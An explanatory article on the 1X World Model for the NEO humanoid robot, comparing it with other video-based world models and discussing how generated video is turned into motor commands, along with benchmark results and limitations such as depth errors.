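# The 1X World Model compared with other video-based world models for robots

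## How robots are taught, and why video models entered robotics

The 1X World Model is a control system for NEO, a humanoid home robot from the Californian company 1X. It takes a spoken or written request and a picture from the robot's cameras, generates a few seconds of video in which NEO carries out the request, and works out the movements that would produce that video. 1X published it on January 12, 2026. Other companies and university groups also use video generators, the kind of software behind Google's Veo, to control, train or test robots. Researchers call such a generator a world model when it predicts how a scene will change, given a text instruction or a robot's actions.

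Roboticists generate a video of a chore before the robot does it because the more direct method, showing the robot what to do, needs more recordings than they can easily collect.

### Learning from demonstrations

A robot needs a program, called a policy, that turns camera images and a request into its next movements. In a humanoid, the policy sets target positions for the joints many times a second. Engineers can write a policy by hand for an assembly line, where each part arrives in the same place, but not for a kitchen, where objects move around.

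Most current policies are therefore neural networks trained to copy people. In teleoperation, a person remotely controls the robot as it does a chore, often using a virtual reality headset, while a computer records the camera images and the operator's command at each moment. Engineers then train the network on many of these demonstrations. The network receives an image and an instruction and outputs a command, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring that command closer to the operator's. Many newer policies output a short run of commands at once, called an action chunk, partly because small errors build up when a network predicts one command at a time.

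Robot demonstrations are in short supply because recording an hour of them takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a working robot. The internet already held the text and pictures used to train language models, but it had few recordings of motor commands. Recordings are also specific to the robot that made them, so the commands that close a two-fingered gripper are of little direct use for a five-fingered hand. DROID, one of the larger public collections, holds more than 50,000 demonstrations, all from a single model of robot arm, according to NVIDIA's guide to video-based robot policies, *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. 1X (2026), in its technical post on the new system, says that tasks a person finds simple require tens of thousands of hours of robot data. One operator working full time would take about ten years to record 20,000 hours.

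### What a vision-language-action model starts with

Engineers need fewer demonstrations if the network has already been trained on other data. A vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of images and texts, can look at a photo of a kitchen and answer in words when asked where the red mug is. To turn it into a vision-language-action model, or VLA, engineers add an output part that produces robot commands and train the combined model on teleoperated demonstrations. The earlier training helps with requests that no operator demonstrated. If the demonstrations include cups but no red mug, the pretrained part can still connect the phrase "red mug" to the object on the counter.

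Well-known VLAs include Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, and NVIDIA's GR00T. 1X also had one, called Redwood. According to *1X*, Segal's profile of the company for Contrary Research, Redwood is a fairly small model of 160 million parameters that 1X revealed in June 2025 to control NEO from images and language goals.

1X criticizes VLAs because the training of vision-language models favors visual and semantic understanding over the prediction of physical dynamics. A caption usually names the things in a picture but rarely describes which way a lid turns or how a shirt folds when lifted by one sleeve. A model trained this way can identify a door handle, but it has to learn from robot data how to pull it, and that data is scarce.

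NVIDIA's guide calls this shortfall the grounding gap, meaning the difference between what a model has learned about language and what it can reliably do in the physical world. The guide adds that training on robot commands can damage the abilities the pretrained network was chosen for. To prevent this, some teams now keep the action part's training signal from changing the rest of the network.

Both critics make alternatives to VLAs, although NVIDIA also makes a VLA. NVIDIA concedes that there are remedies, such as continuing to train on image-text tasks alongside the robot data. The complaint is best read as one about how much demonstration data VLAs need, since they do learn to move but have to learn most of it from demonstrations.

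### From noise to frames

Video generators learn from captioned clips, so the movement is in the training data from the start. Most of the current ones are diffusion models, and their training runs roughly like this:

1. A separate network compresses a clip into a smaller grid of numbers. In Wan 2.1, a video model whose weights anyone can download, the compression is fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, so one position in the grid stands for about 256 pixels.
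2. The training program adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the clip remains visible.
3. The network receives the noisy grid and the caption, and estimates the noise.
4. The program compares the estimate with the noise it actually added and adjusts the network. It repeats this over a very large number of clips.

To generate a video, the program fills a grid with pure noise and gives it to the network with the user's prompt. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and passes the result back, repeating this for perhaps several dozen rounds. The rough layout of the scene tends to appear early and the detail late. A decoder then expands the grid into frames. The standard design generates all the frames of a clip together, which helps keep an object such as a cup consistent from beginning to end. The program can also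 supply a real photograph as the first frame and have the network generate what follows. This is useful for robots because the photograph can come from the robot's own camera.

Many recent models use a related method called flow matching. Training mixes a clean clip *x* with noise *ε* to get (1 − *t*)*ε* + *t x*, and the network learns to predict the direction *x* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the clip. To generate a new clip, the model starts from noise at *t* = 0 and follows the predicted directions in small steps until *t* = 1.

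None of this involves a robot, but to do well on clips of people opening sliding doors, a network has to generate doors that move sideways and hands that stay on the handles. Web video contains many examples of people reaching for things and using tools, usually with some text describing what is happening. The hope is that a model trained on this video already links instructions to physical changes, and so has less to learn from robot data. NVIDIA presents this as a hypothesis, supported by simulations and a few early real-world results but no clean matched comparisons.

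The guide includes a small trial in which Veo 3.1, which had no special training for robot control, was given one image of a robot arm in front of a toaster and asked to show the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The clip was smooth, the background stayed still, and the arm went to the lever before the orange. But the lever never went fully down, the arm seemed to pull it up at moments, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. A single attempt proves little, but this one shows fairly well why roboticists want these models but don't use them unaltered.

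### Three uses, one sliding door

One of the tasks 1X demonstrated in January, opening a sliding door, illustrates the different jobs a video model can do.

When the model is used to control NEO, it takes a camera image of the closed door and the instruction "open the sliding door", and generates a short video of NEO's hand reaching for the handle and sliding the door open. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the actions leading from one image to a later one, converts the video into motor commands, which NEO carries out. A policy that adapts a pretrained video or world model to output robot actions is called a world action model, or WAM. Some WAMs generate the video and the commands together, and a few output commands without generating a finished video.

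A video model can also make training data without any robot having to move. Engineers give it a few hundred images of different doors with the same instruction, and it generates a few hundred clips of a robot opening them. They then infer the commands that would go with each clip and use the clips and commands as extra demonstrations for another policy, perhaps a VLA. Only that policy runs when the robot later faces a real door, so the video model's speed hardly matters. People can discard bad clips before training, but the policy will learn from any they miss.

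For simulation, the model receives the image of the door and a list of robot commands, but no desired result. It outputs a video of what those commands would do. The door may slide open, or the fingers may slip off the handle. Engineers can run a policy through many of these predicted attempts and count the successes before they risk a real robot. A model that always showed the door opening would be useless for this, however good its videos looked. In a steering model, the same bias does harm only when the real door stays shut.

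1X has used the name 1X World Model (1XWM) for two kinds of world model. The 1XWM simulator, from 2024 and 2025, took robot actions and predicted the outcome. The 1XWM policy, from January 2026, takes a prompt and moves the robot.

### UniPi, and the wait for open video models

The idea of steering a robot with generated video predates the current interest in it. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues presented UniPi, which generated a sequence of future images from the current camera frame and a written instruction. A separate network then recovered the robot's actions from consecutive images. The 1XWM policy works in broadly the same way, and 1X names UniPi as a forerunner, along with DreamGen, a later project that used generated video as training data.

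UniPi had few imitators at first, and NVIDIA gives cost as a main reason. No strong video model was openly available, so UniPi had to train its video generator from scratch. The guide's rough estimate for that training is 167 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, far outside the budget of most robotics labs. A single H100, a large NVIDIA training chip, would need about thirteen years at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The resulting system was modest by present standards. It produced low-resolution frames, and its small action network had only a limited set of robot demonstrations to learn from.

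Then companies began to release large video models with downloadable weights, including Wan and NVIDIA's Cosmos. These models kept scenes more consistent, and a lab could now pay only to adapt a finished model. LingBot-VA and DreamZero, two prominent WAMs of 2026, both start from versions of Wan. Methods for producing commands had also improved, with action chunks replacing one-step predictions. According to NVIDIA's guide, WAMs were still a small subfield in October 2025; within months, new papers on them were appearing almost daily. It is hard to say how much the models, the data and the action networks each contributed, because they all improved together, but the cost of training a video model does explain why small labs had stayed away.

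### 1X, NEO and the announcement of January 2026

1X began in 2014 in Moss, Norway, as Halodi Robotics. Segal writes that the company built Eve, a wheeled humanoid for warehouses and security work, before it changed its name in 2023, raised money in a round led by OpenAI's startup fund, and turned toward the home. NEO, its home robot, is 168 centimeters tall, weighs about 30 kilograms, and has a soft body and motors that pull on tendons. 1X considers the human-like build part of its method, since a robot that moves like a person should be able to reuse what a model has learned from videos of people.

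In the press release of January 12, an AI researcher at 1X (2026) said that with the new model "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". The company listed the sliding door, ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair among tasks with no prior examples in NEO's data. In a more restrained technical post from the same day, the company acknowledged that pouring and drawing remained difficult. Trade coverage such as The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) repeated the company's statements with attribution and included no test of them.

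1X opened preorders for NEO on October 28, 2025, at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Customers booked 10,000 robots in five days, by the company's count. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), posted on April 30, said that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California, and that the company's own staff would get the first units. It promised deliveries to some customers within the year and to others later. On November 3, Koetsier (2026) still called the robot "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, an article about a video of a rejected NEO head choosing a film on a television. It is unconfirmed whether any paying customer had a complete NEO at home by early December 2026.

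The Robot Report explained at the launch that early owners can schedule a 1X teleoperator for chores NEO can't manage. The teleoperator guides the robot through the job while it collects training data. The functions 1X promised from the first day are much simpler, such as fetching items and opening the door to guests. In May 2026, Notebookcheck noted that 1X still had not specified which functions would run without human help.

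In the best-known outside trial of NEO, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot around the time of its launch and watched it load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table and fold her sweater. A 1X employee in a virtual reality headset controlled it for all three tasks, according to a secondhand account in Компьютерра's Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch", 2026). The trial took place before the 1XWM policy existed, so it isn't evidence against that policy. But the same article, from late October 2026, still describes scheduled operator sessions as part of what a buyer gets.

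## How 1X adapts a video generator to its robot

A robot that copies a clip from an ordinary video generator usually fails at the task, even when the clip looks convincing. 1X wants a clip to match the view and distances in NEO's camera image, show only movements NEO can make, and contain nothing physically impossible. To get such clips, the company takes a large video model already trained on web data and trains it further, first on video of people's hands and then on recordings of NEO.

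### What goes wrong in an ordinary clip

NEO sees from its head, with its hands reaching into the picture. Web video of someone opening a door tends to show the whole person from a few steps away. If a generator drifts toward that more familiar view, NEO can't match the clip to what is in front of it. Depth errors are harder to spot. If a cup is five centimeters farther back than the clip implies, the clip still looks right, but NEO's fingers close before they reach the cup.

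*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much depth can matter. Its software recovers a robot arm's path from a flat video by estimating how far away each point is, then replays the path in a simulated kitchen. In a test on recordings of tasks the simulated arm had already done correctly, the arm completed 60% of them on replay with the estimated distances and 98% with the simulator's true distances.

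A clip can also show movements that the robot's body doesn't allow, such as those of the four-fingered hand in NVIDIA's toaster trial with Veo 3.1, because no command can move fingers a robot doesn't have. Veo also redrew the arm as a different robot with fewer joints almost as soon as the clip began. NVIDIA's explanation is that Veo relied on a general representation of how robots look and had no accurate model of this one. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that turns generated videos into robot actions and runs them in simulation, reports that smaller distortions cause problems too. Some grippers appeared to reach their target only because the arm had changed shape on the way. A real arm with the same joint angles would have ended up somewhere else.

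The physical errors include objects that jump from place to place, which 1X calls teleportation. *RoboWM-Bench* describes a less obvious error in a clip from Wan 2.6, the strongest model overall in that evaluation. Fingers touch an object without gripping it, yet the object rises. A robot that makes the same movement doesn't lift the object off the table.

Few clips make it through all these steps. Zhao and colleagues tried eight video models on 101 kitchen tasks, and the best of them, Seedance 2.0, led to success 16.5% of the time. Veo 3.1 managed 6.9%. The conversion software caused some of the failures, since it also lost 40% of the correct recordings. Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, used a real robot and an inverse dynamics model, and the success rate fell to about 0% for most of the video models. The exception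 was WoW, a model for robots built by some of the same researchers, at 41%. The inverse dynamics model had trained only on real footage, so unfamiliar-looking images may have caused errors even where the movement was possible.

Video models do better with human hands than with robot arms. With clips of hands from Wan 2.6, converted to gripper movements, the simulated robot in *RoboWM-Bench* pushed a button in 100% of attempts, put an object on a plate in 70% and put one in a drawer in 80%. With clips of a robot arm, it succeeded in 40%, 20% and 0% of attempts at the same tasks. Each task had only ten starting arrangements, and the two kinds of clip went through different conversion methods, but the gap is large. This is probably because training videos contain far more hands than robot arms.

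This gives some support to 1X's case for a humanlike robot, which the company sums up as "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do." However, the benchmark tests only what the model can visualize. The model also has to learn what NEO's hands look like, because they still look different from human hands.

### From web video to NEO

1X starts from a generative video model with 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model is almost ninety times the size of Redwood, the company's earlier VLA. It was trained on web-scale video and takes text instructions. Before 1X adapts it, the model can produce realistic scenes of people and objects, but with the weaknesses just described.

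1X next trains the model on 900 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. The company calls this stage mid-training because it falls between the general training and the final fitting to one robot. Here the model learns how scenes look when the camera moves with the head and when hands reach in from the edge of the frame, partly hiding what they hold. It learns nothing about NEO's motors, since videos of people contain no motor commands. According to 1X, the model captures general manipulation behavior after this stage but still struggles to generate videos of NEO performing tasks.

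The final stage fine-tunes the model on 70 hours of NEO data, which teaches it what NEO looks like and how NEO's arms and hands move. The model can then start from an image from NEO's camera and continue it as video with NEO's own hands in the picture.

1X reports that the finished model can still predict success when the robot would fail, and that some clips look plausible but get contact, shape or distance slightly wrong. The company says fine-tuning reduced these errors considerably. But the original model learned from single-camera footage, in which a small cup nearby can look the same as a large one farther away. As a result, the real robot sometimes reaches too far or not far enough, even when the robot in the generated video succeeds. 1X suggests that depth data or paired cameras might help, but leaves them for future work.

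Seventy hours is far less than the tens of thousands of hours of robot data that 1X says VLAs need. The comparison somewhat understates the new system's data needs, because its inverse dynamics model uses another 400 hours of robot data. The reduction is still large if the method works.

The 900 hours of human video are also modest by the standards of late 2026. *MotionWAM* (2026) describes a similar recipe for another humanoid, the Unitree G1, in which the video model trains on about 2,136 hours of egocentric video of people and humanoids before any training on actions. The paper's rationale is that the model mainly lacks exposure to the first-person view, which video without recorded actions can easily supply. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), published in November, uses up to 50,000 hours of human video with recorded movements. 1X compared 900 hours with none, so its results don't show how much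 a larger collection would add.

Training produces many versions of the network, called checkpoints, and 1X chooses among them partly by comparing the actions in their videos with NEO's real ones. Each checkpoint generates a video for a situation in which NEO's movements were recorded, and the inverse dynamics model infers actions from that video. 1X then compares the inferred and recorded actions using dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes two sequences in time to line them up and adds up the differences that remain. A hand that takes the right path slightly late is therefore penalized much less than one that takes the wrong path. Because the test needs a recording of NEO doing the job, it can't directly favor the checkpoint that is best at jobs NEO has never done.

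### What the 70 hours contain

Of the segments in NEO's fine-tuning data, 69.4% show the robot picking things up, 29.3% show it putting them down, and 1.3% show other actions. If the segments are of similar length, the other actions make up about 55 minutes. 1X filtered the recordings for tabletop work with the hands in view.

The dataset's limited variety matters for the tasks that 1X called novel in its press release, such as ironing, opening a sliding door and brushing hair. A narrow dataset is less likely to contain an unnoticed ironing demonstration, so a model that generates a plausible video of NEO ironing probably learned about ironing from other data. 1X draws the same conclusion about two-handed work and contact with people, neither of which was in the dataset, and credits the web and egocentric video.

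"New" therefore means new to NEO. The web has many videos of people ironing, and the 900 hours of egocentric human video may include some too. Nobody outside 1X can check, because the company has published neither the contents of that set nor the name of the model it started from. The method is meant to take such knowledge from human video, so this overlap wouldn't be a flaw. But the possibility of overlap means the demonstrations can't show how NEO would handle a task that hardly anyone has filmed.

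Some of the listed tasks also overlap with picking and placing. NEO opens a sliding door by reaching for a handle and gripping it, much as it would a cup, and only the sideways pull is unfamiliar. Ironing starts with gripping an iron. Brushing hair requires more, because the brush has to follow a curved surface that moves. A dataset like this one probably helps NEO a lot with the grasp at the start of a task, but much less with the movements that follow.

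Two outside experiments suggest that fine-tuning helps more when the data matches the task. In *RoboWM-Bench*, researchers fine-tuned NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 on 50 real robot recordings for each task. Success rose from 10% to 50% at picking up an object and from 0% to 20% at putting one in a drawer. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on simulated robot episodes outside their test set. The videos looked more like robot footage and the paths improved a little, but success stayed between 4% and 5%. They conclude that the model had learned the style of robot video but not the physics. The two setups differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. For tasks other than picking and placing, 1X's method is closer to Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so the company has to rely on the egocentric video to compensate for the mismatch.

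### Rewriting the captions

Many egocentric datasets describe a clip in only a few words. A label such as "wash dish" leaves out which hand holds the sponge, where the plate starts and which way the hand moves. 1X therefore has a vision-language model write a more detailed caption for each clip before training, without changing the clip. It calls this step caption upsampling. The new caption for the dish clip might be "The left hand tilts a white plate over the sink while the right hand rubs a yellow sponge across it in small circles."

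The method comes from image generation. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues observed that image models often ignored words in a prompt or mixed up their meaning. They suspected that the captions in the training data caused this, so they built a separate model to write very descriptive captions. They found that image models trained on these captions followed prompts substantially better.

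Captions for robot video need to describe what the model has to predict, since the first frame already shows details such as the color of the kitchen wall. *PAN* (2025), another world model, uses captions meant to focus on motion, events and newly appearing objects. Its dataset has 8 million captioned clips from about 4,500 hours of video, or one caption for every two seconds.

1X gives two reasons why this should help NEO. The original video model was trained on detailed text, so a short label is unlike the text it was trained on, and a longer caption ties words to particular movements. The risk is that a vision-language model can describe a grasp that never happened, and the video model will then learn from the mistake.

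If a model is trained on long captions, a user's three-word request won't resemble its training text. One remedy is to expand the request as well. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to expand the instructions for seven general video models. Five did better and two stayed the same, but the gains were small. Wan 2.2, for example, rose from 2.9% to 5.8%, a difference of about three tasks. NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy, which was trained on robot data, did worse with the longer instructions. Similarity to the training text seems to matter more than length.

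### Which videos people accepted

To test whether the egocentric video and the longer captions improved the generated videos, 1X trained one variant of the model with both, one with only the longer captions, and one with neither. Human annotators reviewed videos from each variant and accepted only those that were physically plausible, completed the task, and stayed consistent with NEO's body and abilities.

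The videos came from three sets of 500 starting images, each with a prompt. The in-distribution set was mostly picking and placing, like NEO's own data, but with clutter and awkwardly placed objects. The second set covered new tasks against simple backgrounds, including whisking in a bowl, pulling out a tissue, picking the bigger of two objects and using both hands. For the third set, 1X used an image generator to create household objects and rooms that NEO had never seen, and the only task was picking.

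Longer captions raised the acceptance rate on all three sets. Egocentric video raised it on the new tasks and the invented scenes, but left it unchanged or slightly lowered it on the in-distribution set. 1X suggests that human video may dilute the mix where NEO's own data already covers a task well. That explanation doesn't quite fit the training order, since the model trains on human video before the NEO data, not alongside it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model trained on plenty of footage of NEO picking up cups has little to gain from video of people doing it.

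The acceptance chart's scale stops at 80%, so annotators apparently rejected at least a fifth of the videos from even the best variant. Each rate is based on 500 verdicts, so its standard error is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A gap of less than about six points between two variants could easily be due to chance.

1X did not test egocentric video with short captions, so the benefit of the human video may depend on the captions that came with it. The yes-or-no verdicts also don't show whether the egocentric stage corrected the viewpoint, corrected the physics, or made the model better at understanding words like "whisk". No test set combined a new task with a new, cluttered room, which is what NEO would meet in a customer's home.

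In *Dream.exe*, Zhao and colleagues argue that a video's appearance is a poor guide to whether a robot can use it. They had two vision-language models rate physical plausibility from six frames of each clip, and across eleven model variants the ratings had almost no correlation with the robot's success (−0.03). They write that their four human annotators confirm the pattern, but their published averages suggest otherwise. Across the same variants, the human plausibility ratings correlate with success at about 0.64, and the annotators' guesses about whether the robot would succeed correlate at about 0.88. The sample is small and several of the variants are closely related, but people seem to notice something that the automatic judges miss. This makes 1X's ratings more informative than the paper's main result would suggest. 1X also tested the same three variants on the robot.

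## From generated video to motor commands

A generated clip of NEO opening a door shows where its hands should go but contains no commands for its motors. 1X gets the commands from its inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers the command that would move an arm from one position to another. The more familiar forward dynamics problem is to predict where the arm will end up, given its starting position and a command.

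### Dividing the task

The whole system has to turn a camera image and a request into a video and a matching set of actions. 1X treats this as two predictions:

*p*(video, actions | image, text) = *p*(video | image, text) × *p*(actions | video)

Here *p* stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The video generator supplies the first factor on the right and the IDM supplies the second. The equation is exact only if the request adds no information about the actions beyond what the video shows. That assumption is reasonable for a sliding door, because the hand's path is visible, but less so for "press down on the lid" and "rest your hand on the lid", which can look alike but need different commands. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write the task of their WAM, DreamZero, in nearly the same way, but they train one network to do both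 parts.

The second factor leaves out the request, so the IDM's training recordings don't need task labels. A robot can wave its arms at random, and the recording still shows which commands produced which movements. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, the UniPi paper, that an IDM can learn from a separate, smaller and even suboptimal dataset. The IDM in *EVO-WAM* (2026) trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones, since a robot that drops a cup has still carried out the recorded commands.

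However, the IDM passes on mistakes in the video. *IRIS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans with video and then infers a robot arm's actions. In one group of ten simulated tasks, the arm succeeded 97.4% of the time on nine but only 31% on the other. In that task, the generator produced clips of a bowl rising before the gripper's fingers had closed, and the IDM followed those clips. Ye and colleagues likewise trace most of DreamZero's failures to errors in the video, which the robot faithfully carried out.

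### When the video is right and the actions are wrong

A correct video doesn't guarantee correct actions. Zhang and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on 30 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, then gave it real frames from successful demonstrations instead of generated ones. The arm succeeded in 76.7% of attempts when the objects started where they had in training, and in 19.5% when they started somewhere new.

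The researchers then trained the same IDM on random arm movements before training it on the demonstrations. Success in the new arrangements rose to 56.5%. Some of the remaining failures came from the test itself, which used a fixed series of frames that no longer matched the scene once the arm strayed. When the system generated fresh frames from the arm's current view, success in the new arrangements was 38.0% without the random movements and 73.0% with them.

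These results support 1X's decision to include random movement in its training data. Random movement helps more when demonstrations are scarce. In a later test of the full system, it added 64.7 percentage points when the IDM had 2% of the demonstrations and 2.7 points when it had all of them. It should therefore matter most for movements that NEO's operators have rarely recorded, such as ironing.

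*Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes two other ways to get actions from video. In the first, models learn their own codes for the change between two frames. They need no recorded commands at first, but need some later to translate the codes into commands for a particular robot. The second method tracks an object through the clip and uses ordinary control software to move the robot's hand along with it. According to the survey, tracking generalizes well, but errors build up from one stage to the next.

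*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a system that turns videos of people into videos of a robot. Its inverse dynamics model (IDM) located the wrist less accurately than a reconstruction of the person's hand did, so the researchers used the reconstruction to correct the wrist position and kept the IDM's finger movements. 1X, by contrast, relies on its IDM for the whole action.

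### 1X's inverse dynamics model

1X's *From Video to Action* (2026), the technical post from January, describes an IDM that compares frames eight apart. It resembles the one in DreamGen, the earlier NVIDIA project, but has a different image network. The process has four steps:

1. The program takes frames *t* and *t* + 8 from the generated video.
2. A network based on Depth Anything, a model that estimates distances from a single image, turns each frame into a list of numbers.
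3. A second network, the flow-matching head, starts with random numbers in place of the actions and adjusts them in small steps, guided by the two lists, until they form a sequence of commands.
4. The program moves on to the next pair of frames and repeats the process. It also runs the head from several different sets of random numbers, and averages all the commands that apply to the same moment.

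1X says it compares frames eight apart for efficiency. This probably also improves accuracy, because neighboring frames are almost identical. In a simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate varied by only 2.9 percentage points between gaps of three, five and eight frames, but fell to 33.1% with a gap of one.

1X's post gives a clip length of five seconds but no frame rate. At an assumed 16 frames a second, the clip has 80 frames after the starting image, which is frame 0. The first window runs from frame 0 to frame 8, the next from 1 to 9, and the last from 72 to 80, making 73 windows. Each window produces commands for the eight steps inside it. The step from frame 20 to frame 21 falls inside the windows that start at frames 13 to 20, so it gets eight predictions. If 1X also uses four sets of random numbers, which is another assumption, NEO carries out the average of 32 predictions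 for that step. The step from frame 0 to frame 1 falls inside only one window, so it gets four predictions.

Averaging makes the movement smoother. Because all 32 windows come from one clip, their errors aren't independent, and averaging can't remove an error they share. It therefore reduces the typical error by less than the factor of √32, or about 5.7, that independent errors would allow. Averaging can also make the result worse when two different movements fit the same pair of images. For example, if the hand could go around a cup on the left or the right, the average path would hit the cup. Such ambiguity is unlikely when frames are half a second apart, except where the hand hides its own fingers. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes a refinement that gives more weight to predictions near the middle of a window, because the network has frames from both before and after that moment.

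1X trained the IDM on 400 hours of unfiltered robot recordings, including random play and purposeless movements. 1X says this lets the IDM "faithfully track NEO's motions anywhere", but the company's post gives no error rate for the IDM alone.

Another problem is that the IDM learns from real footage but then receives generated footage. *AMPLIFY* (2025) describes one remedy. Its inverse model can learn from true movements first, and the researchers then train it further on the movements their prediction model outputs, so that it adapts to that model's errors. 1X does not mention such a step.

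### Rejecting clips and comparing checkpoints

1X says it also uses the IDM's metrics to filter out bad videos through rejection sampling, which means generating a clip, checking it, and generating another if it fails. The company doesn't name the metrics, but a simple one would be joint speed. Suppose the inferred commands turn NEO's elbow by 40 degrees between two consecutive frames. At 16 frames a second, that is 640 degrees a second. If the elbow could turn at only 300 degrees a second, the program would discard the clip. If half of all clips pass, the system has to generate two on average to get one that passes, and if a fifth pass, it has to generate five.

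A check like this can detect a movement NEO can't make, but not a smooth, feasible reach toward the wrong place. 1X also didn't use it in most of its published robot trials, which used one generated clip per attempt.

1X's other check, the comparison of checkpoints by dynamic time warping, works as follows. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the recorded actions, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on the inferred ones, and *d* the difference between any two. The program fills in a table in which each entry is

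*D*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ) + min[*D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)]

The calculation starts from *D*(0, 0) = 0 and treats all other entries outside the table as infinite. The three options in the brackets are one step forward in the recording, in the inferred sequence, or in both. The last entry is the total distance.

Take a single elbow joint whose recorded angles are 0, 10, 20 and 20 degrees. One checkpoint's video leads to 0, 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the right movement one step late. The table comes out like this:

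| Recorded angle | Inferred 0° | Inferred 0° | Inferred 10° | Inferred 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10° | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20° | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 20° | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The distance, in the bottom right corner, is 0. If another checkpoint's video leads to elbow angles of 0, 10, 10 and 10 degrees, the elbow never bends far enough, and the distance is 20. A plain step-by-step comparison would give both checkpoints a score of 20, so it wouldn't distinguish a late movement from a wrong one.

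With many joints, the method normally stretches time for all of them together. A hand that closes too late relative to the arm therefore still adds to the distance, which is right because the hand would miss the cup. But the method penalizes differences in speed too little for tasks in which overall speed matters, such as tossing something into a bin.

### Why one camera can misjudge distance

NEO sometimes reaches too far or not far enough because a small, close object can look the same to a single camera as a larger one farther away. An object's width in an image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. A cup 8 centimeters wide and 50 centimeters away therefore looks the same as a cup of the same shape that is 8.8 centimeters wide and 55 centimeters away, since 8 / 50 and 8.8 / 55 both equal 0.16. If the real cup is the larger one and the video model generates a reach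 for the smaller one, NEO's fingers close 5 centimeters short.

The IDM may work correctly in this case. NEO's hand is always the same size, so the IDM can learn how large it looks at each distance and correctly infer that the hand in the clip stops at 50 centimeters. The mistake is in the clip, which shows the hand meeting the cup at the wrong distance. The Depth Anything network may help the IDM locate the hand more precisely, but it can't correct a clip that has already been generated.

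A single image usually contains other clues to distance. The base of a more distant cup on the same table appears higher in the picture, and shadows and familiar objects also help. A video model can learn to use these clues, which is presumably why many of NEO's grasps succeed. A second camera would measure the distance more directly. If the cameras were 6 centimeters apart and had a focal length of 500 pixels, the nearer cup would shift by 500 × 6 / 50 = 60 pixels between the two views, and the farther one by about 55.

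Zhang and colleagues address the problem in two ways. Their generator adds an estimated distance to every pixel of its plan, although it learned those distances from another single-camera model and may repeat that model's mistakes. Their IDM also receives a live image from a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows the gap between the fingers and the object. On a real arm, the system succeeded in 75.3% of 150 trials with the wrist image and 56.0% without it. The largest gains came in tasks where the side camera often couldn't see the target, so the wrist camera helped with more than judging distance.

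### The argument for a human-like body

1X's case for a human-like body rests on how the robot responds to contact as well as on its shape. If NEO's arms give way when they touch something, as a person's do, then friction, inertia and contact should often be similar enough for the video model's predictions to hold. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has also linked NEO's ability to learn from video to years of work on making it "as close to human as possible".

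The part of the argument about shape is strong, because it concerns geometry, which is what video shows best. A robot with fingers and a thumb can hold scissors the way people in videos do, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to find another way. A robot with arms about as long as a person's can also reach most of the places a person can from the same position.

Compliance, an arm's tendency to give way on contact, reduces the damage from small errors. A compliant arm behaves roughly like a spring, so the force it exerts is its stiffness multiplied by the distance between its target and the point where something stops it. If an error in the generated video puts the target 2 centimeters below a tabletop, an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per meter would press with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. An arm with a stiffness of 300 newtons per meter would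 press with only 6 newtons. These figures are invented, but they show why a compliant robot can better tolerate an imprecise video, although compliance doesn't help if the error makes the hand stop short of a cup.

The same example shows that video can leave out force. If NEO presses an iron onto a board with a target 1 centimeter below the surface, and then 3 centimeters below, the board stops the iron at the same height both times. The images are almost identical, but the softer arm presses with 3 newtons in the first case and 9 in the second. An IDM trained on both recordings can't determine from the images which command to give. Averaging its predictions would tend to produce a command between the two, regardless of how much force the shirt needs. A sponge is easier because it visibly flattens under pressure.

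Friction is also hard to see, since a wet glass can look much like a dry one. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists friction, compliance, sensing, force limits and fingertip shape among the differences between human and robot hands. It suggests learning what to grasp and in what order to make contact from videos of people, and learning the precise actions from robot data.

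According to 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* ("1X NEO robot's hands get a major upgrade"), NEO's new hands, announced in July, have 25 independently movable joints, compared with 27 in a human hand, and sensors for pressure, sideways force and slipping. They can reportedly shift from pinching a grape to supporting it from below when it starts to fall. The article adds, citing Wired, that engineers preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the demonstrated movements. The IDM that 1X described in January takes only images as input, so it would need changes to use the new sensors.

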